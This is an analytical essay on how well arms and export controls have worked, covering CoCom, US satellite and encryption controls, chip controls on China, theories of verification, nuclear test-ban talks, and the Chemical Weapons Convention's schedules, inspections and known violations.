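Even if the West's lead were measured correctly, its cause would still be uncertain. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy was bad at using the technology it obtained. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, which they could miss if they installed unfamiliar equipment, and few commercial customers or competitors pushed them to improve. At one chemical plant, managers made the British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and the number of turns. Copying was also so slow that by the time Soviet engineers had fully reproduced a Western plant, Western firms had moved on to newer technology.

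A country with these problems would have lagged even without an embargo, so some of the lead that officials credited to CoCom was due to Soviet central planning. But the same weakness may have made the embargo more effective, since an economy that was bad at developing its own technology had fewer ways to replace what it couldn't import. Kemp drew a similar conclusion about Libya's centrifuges. Nobody can separate the two effects with much confidence. A controller facing a better-organised rival should not expect the delay that CoCom seemed to achieve.

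Lind and Mastanduno find that controls tend to grow, because an adversary's civilian and military industries share technology, because politicians use trade to punish bad behaviour, and because legislators attack officials for being lax. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Americans were outraged that Soviet units were using trucks from a plant with Western equipment, which American officials had earlier treated as harmless. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on keeping controls on personal computers, which, as *The Economist* observed at the time, anyone could buy "at a thousand different places". A longer list of controlled goods takes more work to enforce and gives allied firms more reasons to cheat.

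Their next lesson is that controls leak, because a determined government will smuggle, steal or buy through other countries. The last is that allies can quarrel over controls even when cooperation should be fairly easy. CoCom's members feared the same enemy, and trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most a tenth of their total trade. Yet when Washington tried to impose its own controls on companies in allied countries, it caused political crises within NATO.

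These lessons come from a single embargo, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens. The narrow list of the 1960s is some evidence that the growth of the lists did the damage. But officials lengthened the lists partly because military power came to depend more on electronics, and a list that stayed short might have missed the most important technologies. Lind and Mastanduno expect the current controls on chip exports to China to face greater difficulties, because Chinese firms are much better at absorbing technology than Soviet firms were and many more allied companies depend on the Chinese market.

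### Satellites and encryption

The American satellite rules are an example of a country imposing controls without the other sellers. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed, and members of Congress later suspected that American companies had helped Chinese missile engineers by advising on launch failures. From March 1999 a new law placed commercial satellites under the same licensing system as weapons. European governments didn't adopt equivalent rules, and European manufacturers soon offered satellites without American parts, which customers could launch on Chinese rockets without approval from the United States.

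Gallagher and colleagues report that the American market share fell by 30 percentage points, which gives some indication of how much the controls hurt American firms. Some of the fall probably had other causes, because European firms were becoming more competitive anyway. But the controls had little apparent benefit to offset the loss, since China could still get comparable satellites. In 2013 Congress let the president return most commercial satellites to ordinary export licensing, though not for sales to China.

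Encryption was even harder to control, because a program can be copied at almost no cost. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each added bit doubles the number of possible keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In the 1990s the United States generally restricted exports of mass-market software to 40-bit keys. There are about a trillion of these, few enough for computers of the time to try them all. American customers could buy versions with 128-bit keys, which have far too many possibilities for any computer to do the same.

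Foreign customers didn't have to accept the weaker version. In a 1999 survey, Lance Hoffman and colleagues found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 used strong methods. Foreign companies could also meet almost any demand, because software is easy to copy. This looks like an especially clear case of foreign availability, and open-weight AI models raise the same problem. However, Hoffman and colleagues counted products rather than sales, so their survey doesn't show how many foreign customers had switched.

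The official test for foreign availability never settled whether encryption exports should be controlled. The regulation that defines the test exempts encryption products from mandatory review if they moved from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list after a presidential order of November 1996. In that order, President Clinton said that exporting such products could harm American interests even where comparable products existed abroad.

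The limits on key length had some logic, because most people never choose an encryption product and use whatever comes with their software. If popular American programs had weak encryption, intelligence agencies could still read much ordinary foreign traffic, even though a careful criminal or government could install something stronger. This is consistent with the partial success that Vermeer found. The limits also cost American software companies sales to customers who cared about security. In January 2000 the government largely dropped them for retail products.

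### The chokepoint fallacy and the value of delay

In satellites and encryption, alternative suppliers already existed or were close to the market. Some critics argue that a control can also create new suppliers, even where the controlling countries start with a near monopoly. Ansgar Baums argues this about semiconductors in the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024). He complains that policymakers use "chokepoint" without defining it clearly, and that some experts treat it as another name for a leading position in the market. But a company that leads because its product is the best or cheapest doesn't hold a chokepoint if a worse product would still do the buyer's job.

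Baums mainly argues that the American controls of 2022 changed Chinese companies' incentives, and so helped domestic chip suppliers in a way that subsidies alone had not. The Chinese government had worried about its dependence on foreign chips since at least 2009. A national investment fund raised roughly $20 billion after 2014 and another $32 billion in 2019, with unimpressive results. Chinese technology companies wanted to compete abroad, so they bought better and cheaper foreign components and gave little business to domestic suppliers. Once the controls took away that choice, local suppliers gained customers who urgently needed their products, and established firms such as Huawei sent engineers to help them improve.

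The seller meanwhile loses revenue that it might have spent on staying ahead. Baums cites an estimate by the US Chamber of Commerce in China that American companies would lose $83 billion in annual sales and 124,000 jobs if they lost the Chinese market completely. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, put the loss to American makers of chip-manufacturing equipment at $1.4 billion to $5.2 billion in annual sales. The Rhodium estimate is more relevant because the Chamber's figure describes a total break in trade, which is much more than the controls required.

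Baums relies heavily on interviews with people in the industry, and on executives' opinion that no technical lead lasts long. These sources know the technology well, but they also earn money from selling it. His own history shows that China wanted to replace foreign chips long before 2022, so the controls can't explain the whole effort. They probably changed how fast it moved and how willing Chinese companies were to take part. That still supports his conclusion if the Chinese replacements arrive early and work well enough.

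Defenders of controls can accept most of this and still disagree with the conclusion. If a substitute takes years to develop, the buyer must meanwhile go without the item or use something worse, and divert money and engineers from other projects. By Mistry's estimate, India's missile programme lost years even though it succeeded in replacing foreign suppliers.

One side of the disagreement counts the benefit of a control, which is the harm it prevents while the buyer lacks a good substitute. The other counts the seller's losses for as long as the control lasts, and the influence that the controlling country gives up once the buyer no longer needs its goods. If a comparable item is already on sale elsewhere, the control has almost no benefit, but the losses remain. If the buyer needs ten years to make a substitute, even a control that causes large losses may be worth having. Keeping the control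 after the substitute arrives adds to the losses and prevents no further harm.

The fallacy argument is therefore strongest against a control that one country imposes on a large, skilled buyer, particularly if the buyer's own companies would have preferred to keep buying foreign goods. It is also strong when the technology changes slowly, as with the basic centrifuge that Kemp studied, because even a late copy is useful.

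The case for delay is stronger when all the capable suppliers take part and the item depends on skills that take years to acquire. Rapid technical change can also help, since a buyer that copies last year's equipment may remain behind, as the Soviet Union did in electronics. Most importantly, the controlling governments need a use for the time gained. A few years can be decisive if a negotiation is under way or a defence is nearly ready. If the governments have no use for the time, the buyer will still reach the same capability later, probably with its own industry to supply it and no reason to heed its former suppliers.

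## What inspectors can see and what they can tell apart

Governments can use a delay well only if they know how far the other side has got. To find out, they must detect an activity and then work out whether it is forbidden. A missile silo is easy to find on satellite photographs because it is large and stays in one place, and easy to identify because it has no ordinary civilian use. The purpose of a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, is much harder to judge. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. An inspector could even take a sample from it without learning what the owner plans to grow next month.

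A detectable signature may reveal an activity without showing what kind it is. The uranium dust that inspectors collect can reveal both, but a large electricity bill shows only that someone is running a lot of equipment.

### Distinguishability and integration

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, yet states have managed to limit some weapons and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) attributes part of the difference to two properties of the technology.

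Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a forbidden use from a permitted one, or in the study, a military use from a civilian one. It depends on whether the two versions look different, whether they are developed and deployed differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to distinguish from a civilian ship on all four counts. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Long-range rockets have low integration because they do little besides carry warheads or satellites. Ships are highly integrated, since both navies and merchants use them for many jobs.

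Inspectors need closer access when distinguishability is low. That access is riskier for the state granting it when integration is high, because inspectors will see things the agreement doesn't cover. An inspector checking that a commercial drone factory isn't making armed drones might also learn how the firm builds its power systems. Each property can be high or low, which gives four zones.

| | Low integration | High integration |
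|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to an agreement | States rely on their own intelligence or restrict where inspectors go |
| **Hard to tell apart** | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them | "Dead zone": states need intrusive inspections and can't tolerate them |

Prospects for control are worst in the dead zone, where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the inspections needed to distinguish them would expose other military secrets. States can manage either problem alone. They can send inspectors into nuclear plants to tell a bomb programme from a power programme, because the plants reveal little about the rest of the host's armed forces. If they fear inspectors in their shipyards, they can rely on spies instead, who can recognise a battleship without inspecting it up close.

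Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 weapon technologies, from firearms to cyber weapons. Five changed enough over time to count twice, making 29 episodes.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration (military / civilian) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 1945–2020 | Low | Low / low | Agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical, 1850–2020 | Low | Low / high | Agreement with intrusive inspections |
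| Biological, 1915–1953 | Low | Low / low | Agreement not to use the weapons first |
| Biological, 1953–2020 | Low | Low / high | Ban without verification |
| Drones, 1982–2006 | High | High / low | Agreement that relies on national intelligence |
| Drones, 2006–2020 | Low | High / high | Proposals but no agreement |
| Cyber weapons, 1969–2020 | Low | High / high | Proposals but no agreement |

Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none contradicts it. The lack of contradictions is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 22 of the episodes fall in the two mixed zones, where the theory expects "modest" prospects, so a signed treaty and a failed negotiation can both count in its favour. Chemical and recent biological technology have identical scores but very different outcomes, and Vaynman and Volpe put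 them in different zones only after studying whether military or commercial worries had prevailed in each negotiation. The study also counts motor vehicles, which are in the dead zone, as strong support, although it lists no attempt to limit them.

The theory is more accurate about the kind of monitoring states choose. In eight cases where a weapon was easy to recognise but widely used, governments agreed limits and relied entirely on their own intelligence to check compliance. They accepted inspectors in the nuclear and chemical cases, where the weapon was hard to recognise.

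### Rockets and satellites

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on both superpowers' long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences. American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space facilities, but it reported in 1962 that the space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites, so finding a site did not show what it was for. The rocket that launched Sputnik, the first satellite, was a modified ballistic missile. The American plan therefore required each side to declare its rocket factories, announce every launch and let observers examine the vehicle beforehand. The Soviet Union refused. Vaynman and Volpe found in the archives that American officials also had private doubts, because they feared that inspections would reveal details of American warheads.

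By about 1970, missiles and space rockets had diverged. Missiles sat in hardened silos in remote places and, later, on mobile launchers, while space rockets grew larger and stood for days on well-known launch pads. In the strategic arms talks of the 1970s, the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the superpowers agreed on limits for intercontinental missiles.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this change to better surveillance satellites. Vaynman and Volpe say the rockets themselves mattered independently of surveillance, and cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate in which analysts distinguished the rockets by their boosters and launch facilities. Both explanations can be right, since a silo helps identify a missile only if someone can see the silo. Politics had also changed. In 1964 the Soviet Union was behind in missiles and expected to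 catch up, so it had a reason to refuse a freeze even if compliance could be checked well.

Satellites, by contrast, became harder to tell apart. Early ones did a few simple jobs, and American analysts could usually tell which job each one did. In 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and their treaty did not provide for inspections. During the 1970s spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock, and one that can repair a satellite can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. Talks failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might disclose too much about other American space systems, which by then served much of the armed forces and many businesses.

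### What inspection gives away

Coe and Vaynman model this difficulty formally. One state might arm in secret while another monitors it, with a chance *p* of catching a violation. To deter cheating, *p* must be at least some minimum, *p*<sub>min</sub>. But more access also teaches the monitoring state things it could use in a war. Above some maximum, *p*<sub>max</sub>, it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. A deal with inspections is possible only if *p*<sub>min</sub> ≤ *p*<sub>max</sub>. For example, if deterrence requires a 70% chance of detection, but any access that gives more than 50% would expose the host's air defences, no schedule of inspections could satisfy both sides.

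If spying alone reaches the minimum, no inspectors are needed. Coe and Vaynman explain the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 this way, since those treaties limited battleships, which took years to build, mostly in the open. They also show that if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This result assumes that a state can make detection certain by granting enough access, which is reasonable for battleships but doubtful for a fermenter, because a state may only be planning the forbidden use.

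Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this because he feared for his own safety. He had some reason to, because the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The office that hid the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors couldn't examine one without learning about the other. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had weapons.

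Better procedures can sometimes ease the problem. In the 1980s the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. Its later proposal gave inspectors access to one missile factory, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but revealed no technical details of other missiles. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), is about such political causes. According to New Books Network's summary, it argues that domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

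### Three inspections or seven

The talks on banning nuclear tests show what happens when instruments detect an event but can't identify it. Seismometers could pick up an underground explosion in the Soviet Union but couldn't always tell it from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send people to look. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections, compared with the 20 the United States suggested. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was again talking of two or three.

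In April the United States and Britain proposed a compromise, believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, according to the news report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* in Papers Past. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks records that Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections on 15 July. The American and British negotiators then said that, as a first step, they would accept a ban without inspections on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

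Both governments said they wanted a full ban, and their positions on inspections differed by only four visits a year. Daley says no technical expert had produced either side's number, and that each was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The United States argued that underground tests below five kilotons could escape detection, but by March 1963 The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* was arguing that advances in seismology made the American demand look unwarranted. American opponents of a ban stressed that a tester could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. This was possible, though Daley notes that they could make it look easier than it was by choosing assumptions that favoured the cheater. The two sides also disagreed over whether to have three or seven automatic seismic stations, which Wiesner, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for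 Science and Technology*, told Kennedy would add relatively little.

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off helps explain why inspection was so contentious and why the final treaty left out underground tests, the only category that required inspection. It doesn't explain why three visits would be safe and seven would not. The superpowers then moved their testing underground, and the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, concludes that the treaty made it easier for them to go on developing weapons.

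### A ban without verification

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. Leaving out verification made technical sense because offensive and defensive research use the same equipment and often the same microbes, so inspectors would have needed access to a great many laboratories and factories.

Political reasons mattered at least as much at the time. The Soviet Union would not accept on-site inspection. The United States had already decided to give up its own biological weapons because it saw little military use for them. It assumed that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat, but it was wrong about Soviet interest in the weapons. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the United States might never have accepted the treaty if it had understood Soviet intentions. A state can accept a ban it cannot verify if it thinks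 it would lose little when others break it.

The dates also make the technical explanation less convincing for 1972. Vaynman and Volpe count biotechnology as highly integrated from 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA. But they say commercial uses multiplied only after 1973, when researchers could modify living organisms, so the 1972 treaty came before the industry whose secrets inspectors might have exposed.

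Their theory fits the later history better. By the time governments tried to add a verification protocol, biotechnology companies had valuable research to protect and lobbied hard against inspections, whereas the chemical industry had accepted them under the chemical weapons treaty. The attempt failed in the early 2000s. Daley attributes the failure partly to the technology and partly to ordinary political disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls.

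### The technologies the study leaves out

Vaynman and Volpe deliberately exclude most enabling technologies, which seriously limits what can be learned about them from this evidence. Their 24 cases are weapons and the vehicles that carry them. The set leaves out components, technologies that only improve a weapon's performance, support systems such as railways, and means of production. Semiconductors and high-performance computers are both excluded.

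They give rough scores to twelve excluded technologies, and ten of these, including semiconductors and high-performance computers, are hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They add that no international agreements limit such technologies. Nearly everything with dead-zone properties has therefore escaped control, but they don't count this as support for their lesson, because states had little to gain from limiting electricity or engines and seldom thought of trying.

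The statement about agreements is also too broad. Elsewhere the study counts export-control arrangements such as the Missile Technology Control Regime as agreements. By that standard CoCom, which limited trade in computers and machine tools for decades, was also an agreement. There seems to be no agreement in which states restrict their own use of such technologies.

So the 29 episodes aren't a record of failed attempts to control enabling technologies. The reasoning may still apply, because inspectors in a computer centre could see too much whether or not anyone calls the computers weapons. The closest test is the nuclear case, where inspectors check a means of production, the enrichment plant, though few other industries need one.

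In 2023, Vaynman and Volpe expected efforts to control military AI to meet "insurmountable challenges", because military uses would be hard to tell from civilian ones and the technology would be widely used. They suggested regulating what states do with AI rather than what they possess, although governments could then respond only after the harm was done. Daley is a little more hopeful about large clusters of AI chips, which he places between the silo and the fermenter. Outsiders can find the building and its power supply, but the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

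## High civilian value and the case of chemical weapons

Chemical weapons are a harder test than enriched uranium of the idea that controls work only when a technology has modest civilian value. Phosgene, a gas that killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War, is now widely used to make plastics, and companies trade many weapon precursors in bulk to make pesticides, dyes and medicines. Vaynman and Volpe gave chemical technology the same scores as modern biotechnology, yet international inspectors routinely visit chemical factories and have no right to visit biological ones.

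The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997. Its members may not develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that they comply. Its founders modelled it on the IAEA, as Wasil and colleagues note, but the IAEA tracks a handful of rare materials, while the OPCW has to monitor an industry that makes thousands of useful chemicals.

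### A ban by intent

Negotiators defined a chemical weapon by its purpose rather than by a list of banned substances. Listing phosgene would have shut down part of the plastics industry, but leaving it out would have let armies stockpile a proven weapon. Under Article II of the treaty, which the OPCW publishes, any toxic chemical or precursor counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical attack, and law enforcement.

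Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. It allows a waterworks to keep chlorine but treats the same chlorine as a chemical weapon if someone puts it in a bomb. Because the rule mentions quantities, inspectors who find no bombs can still ask a company why it holds fifty tonnes of a precursor when it sells no product made from it. The rule also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

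Inspectors can't see intent, so the treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that guide what they check. A chemical missing from all three can still be a chemical weapon. The schedules rank chemicals by their relevance to warfare and their commercial use, according to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (UKNA, 2016), a guide for British firms from the office that applies the treaty in Britain. Schedule 1 chemicals, such as nerve agents, have a history as weapons and almost no other use. Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses. Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, have served as weapons or precursors but also have large civilian markets, and the OPCW (2022) lets governments report their national totals in thousands of tonnes. A fourth category covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because their equipment might be able to make listed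 ones.

| Category | Yearly amount above which inspectors may visit | Minimum notice | Longest routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any declared production facility | 24 hours before inspectors reach the country | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

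A British firm that expects to make 150 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical next year must tell the government beforehand, but inspectors won't visit. UKNA's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) sets the threshold for this declaration at 30 tonnes. If the firm expands to 250 tonnes, the OPCW can select its site for inspection. The treaty text on the Federation of American Scientists' website requires the OPCW to choose sites at random, weighted by factors such as a fair geographical spread. The firm would get at least five days' notice, and the visit could last no more than a day, not counting the time inspectors need to write their report.

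If the same 150 tonnes were a Schedule 2 precursor with a 10-tonne threshold for inspection, the plant would be at fifteen times the threshold. Inspectors would give two days' notice and could stay for four days. They could also inspect customers that used more than 10 tonnes of the precursor, because the Schedule 2 thresholds cover production, processing and consumption. The firm could not run this business with a Schedule 1 chemical, because the treaty allows these only for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes, and no country may hold more than a tonne of them in total.

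An organic chemical that is on none of the treaty's schedules might require no paperwork. India's national authority for the treaty, NACWC, puts the general threshold for declaring a plant at 200 tonnes a year. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements that are common in warfare agents.

### Declarations and inspections

Each government collects its firms' declarations and sends them to the OPCW. It also reports imports and exports of listed chemicals, so the OPCW can compare what one country says it shipped with what another says it received. The two figures often differed for mundane reasons. According to the World Trade Organization (WTO), governments had no agreed understanding of "import" and "export" until 2008, when the treaty's members defined them by the physical movement of the chemical from one country to another.

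A routine inspection team usually has two to four people. After a briefing from the company, they inspect the plant, compare its records with its declaration, and sometimes take samples. They check whether the declared figures are consistent, whether anyone has secretly made Schedule 1 chemicals, and whether listed chemicals have gone to a forbidden use. If a plant bought enough raw material for 300 tonnes of product but recorded only 200, the company would have to account for the rest.

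The inspectors arrive knowing little about how the plant works, because firms don't have to declare their manufacturing processes. Government officials accompany the inspectors and help the company keep confidential information out of view. This makes it less likely that inspectors will learn too much, which is the danger in Coe and Vaynman's model.

The treaty has a stronger tool for suspected cheating, the challenge inspection. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member's territory, declared or not, on 12 hours' notice, for up to 84 hours. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block the request only by a three-quarters vote. Britain and a few other countries have rehearsed such inspections, but no member has requested a real one in the treaty's almost thirty years in force. A government that demanded a search and found nothing would look foolish, might reveal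 its intelligence sources, and could expect a demand in return. The power may still deter some cheating, though probably less than if members had used it.

### The Australia Group and the chemical industry

Export controls on precursors are older than the treaty. During its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, Iraq built a chemical arsenal largely from materials and equipment bought from foreign companies, many of them in Western Europe. Much of this trade was legal. In March 1984 United Nations specialists confirmed that mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun had harmed Iranian soldiers. Several governments began to require licenses to export certain precursors, but their lists differed, and a buyer refused in one country could try another with a shorter list, much as methamphetamine makers found other sellers.

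Australia proposed that the suppliers agree on a common list, and fifteen countries met in Brussels in June 1985. The Australia Group now has 43 members, including the European Union. It has no treaty and no inspectors. Members agree on which precursors, biological materials and types of production equipment to control, and each licenses exports under its own law. A member that refuses a sale tells the others, and any member thinking of approving essentially the same sale should first consult the member that refused.

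The group came too late to disarm Iraq, which had already built much of its production capacity and went on to kill thousands of Kurds with gas at Halabja in 1988. Iran and other developing countries complain that the group works as a cartel, because suppliers may still refuse a country's orders after it has joined the convention and admitted inspectors. Group members reply that the convention itself forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons, so they have to look at who is buying.

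Chemical companies could have fought the treaty, but they supported it, which made a large difference to what it could require. They needed to repair their reputation after Iraq, and they had little to lose because hardly any of them made money from nerve agents. Governments consulted them early, including at a conference in Canberra in 1989, and companies took part in trial inspections that helped negotiators work out how to protect trade secrets. Companies also had a reason to want their own governments to join, since the treaty restricts members' trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the American industry's trade association warned that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in sales.

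Companies also do much of the daily work of applying the controls, which an inspectorate of a few hundred people could not do for the whole industry. The *CWC Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme* (2006) gives them a sample company policy and advice on keeping records, training staff and trading listed chemicals.

### The record

The convention has 193 members. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only countries outside it, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025). The last declared stockpile was gone by 7 July 2023, when workers in Kentucky destroyed a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin. By NACWC's count, eight countries had declared and destroyed 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents.

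The tonnage of chemical weapons destroyed is extraordinary, but it is weak evidence about control of the civilian industry. Most of it belonged to Russia and the United States, which had agreed in 1990, before the treaty existed, to destroy most of their stocks. Industry inspections are more relevant, and the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 of them in 2025, across 39 countries. Inspectors went to 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 49 Schedule 2 sites, 10 Schedule 3 sites and 130 plants making unlisted chemicals. The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027.

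No routine industry inspection is publicly known to have exposed a weapons programme. Perhaps inspections deter companies and governments from misusing commercial plants, or perhaps the cheating happens elsewhere. The known serious violations involved state programmes and military sites, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

The system also depends on governments that don't always do their share. In late 2025, 62 members still had no law to carry out the treaty or only a partial one, and a government without such a law may be unable to make its firms declare anything. In November 2026 the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, said members had failed to pay about €20 million, a quarter of the year's budget. She had asked every division to pause operational work from 1 December, according to *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), a report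 by the Russian state news agency TASS.

### Where the controls failed

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, killed more than twenty people with sarin in 1994 and 1995, most of them on the Tokyo underground. The convention was not yet in force. Japan belonged to the Australia Group, but the sect bought its chemicals inside Japan through companies it controlled, and export licences don't cover domestic sales. The convention now requires its members to enforce the ban on everyone in their territory, but its declaration thresholds are suited to detecting military programmes, which need many tonnes. Protection against a small group depends mainly on national police, sellers who report odd orders, and the difficulty of the chemistry. Aum's sarin was impure even though the sect had trained chemists and a great deal of money.

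Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a chemical attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed more than 1,400 civilians, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Inspectors verified the destruction of the stocks Syria declared, but they soon doubted that the declaration was complete. By March 2026 they had resolved only 7 of the 26 problems they had found in it. They made little progress until President Assad fell in December 2024 and a new government let them in. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that more than 100 others may have been involved in its chemical weapons program. In May 2026 inspectors found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons, and in August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs.

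Inspection is difficult even when the government cooperates. In January 2026, inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that the OPCW had asked the Syrian authorities to keep in place, but found them gone. Officials said the cylinders had been removed a month earlier and reportedly destroyed by a local scrapyard.

Syria's chlorine attacks exposed a different weakness. Chlorine's high civilian value did prevent control of its supply. It is on none of the schedules because the world makes tens of millions of tonnes a year for plastics, water treatment and many other uses. In January 2026 OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on caves at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. An earlier OPCW inquiry had identified an industrial chlorine cylinder. The general purpose criterion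 made the attack illegal and gave investigators grounds to assign blame, but no declaration or factory inspection would have stopped it.

The Novichok poisonings posed the opposite problem, because the substance has no civilian market and kills in tiny amounts. In 2018 attackers used one of these Soviet-designed nerve agents against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, later died after contact with it. Britain blames Russia, which denies involvement. The treaty's schedules did not cover Novichok agents at the time, so in November 2019 members added them and another group of nerve agents to Schedule 1. This was the first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect.

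The new entries were already in force when someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020. The OPCW found that the substance resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not on the list. In February 2026 five European governments said that another poison, epibatidine, had killed Navalny in 2024. This toxin comes from a South American frog, and chemists have made it since the 1990s in the search for painkillers. It is more poisonous than the nerve agent VX, and it too is unlisted. The OPCW's head replied that using any toxic chemical to kill makes it a chemical weapon, whatever its origin.

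Tear gas is especially hard to monitor because it is legal for police but illegal as a method of warfare. OPCW members don't have to accept regular inspections of their police stocks, so the OPCW can't check that the tear gas stays with the police. OPCW laboratories confirmed that grenade and soil samples Ukraine collected along the front contained the tear gas CS. In November 2026, Britain endorsed a Ukrainian report that blamed Russian forces and called for the OPCW itself to identify those responsible (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

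The penalties for violations have been mostly diplomatic. Members suspended some of Syria's treaty rights in 2021 and had restored them by October 2026. Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council in 2023 and has failed in every attempt to win it back, most recently receiving 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's 111 (TASS, *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*, 2026).

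### What made up for high civilian value

Chemical weapons controls worked despite the chemicals' high civilian value, mainly because regulators could name the dangerous molecules and measure how much of each a plant made. Laboratory tests can usually determine whether a sample contains a listed chemical, and a factory that makes 250 tonnes of something produces invoices, tank readings and shipping papers. Inspectors can use tonnage to decide where to ask questions, though it doesn't prove intent. Regulators would need a comparably measurable quantity to sort AI work into tiers in the same way.

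The tiers keep the burden of regulation low. Nerve agents, which have almost no civilian use, are almost prohibited, while plants that make bulk chemicals file a yearly form and are occasionally inspected. The industry would probably have opposed the treaty if every plant that handled a precursor had faced Schedule 1 rules. Gallagher and colleagues judge that the security benefits of such cooperative arrangements, in chemistry and two other fields, have outweighed their relatively low costs.

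Tracking quantities can reveal a weapons program only if the program needs enough of a chemical to stand out from civilian trade. A military stockpile takes hundreds or thousands of tonnes of agent, which is enough to show up in the trade of a Schedule 2 precursor. A few cylinders of chlorine would go unnoticed in a market of millions of tonnes, and an assassin needs so little poison that no threshold would catch it. The range of cases that tracking can catch may also be shrinking. In 2025 the OPCW's head warned that new methods make fentanyl and other dangerous synthetic opioids quicker, easier and cheaper to produce, and called this a threat to verification.

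Sceptics can argue that the design deserves little of the credit, because governments were giving up weapons they didn't much want. Gas drifts with the wind, and troops with masks and protective suits can survive it. The United States and Russia also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. These facts explain much of why the largest owners agreed to disarm. The argument is less convincing for weaker states, since Iraq found gas useful against poorly protected Iranian soldiers and Syria used it against unprotected civilians.

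Another explanation is that chemical weapons were already taboo. Governments had condemned poison gas in an 1899 declaration and banned its use in war in the 1925 Geneva Protocol. In the Second World War, European armies held large stocks but did not use them on the battlefield, though fear of retaliation probably mattered too. The taboo made it embarrassing to defend the weapons in public, which must have helped the negotiators, though it had not stopped Iraq from using them.

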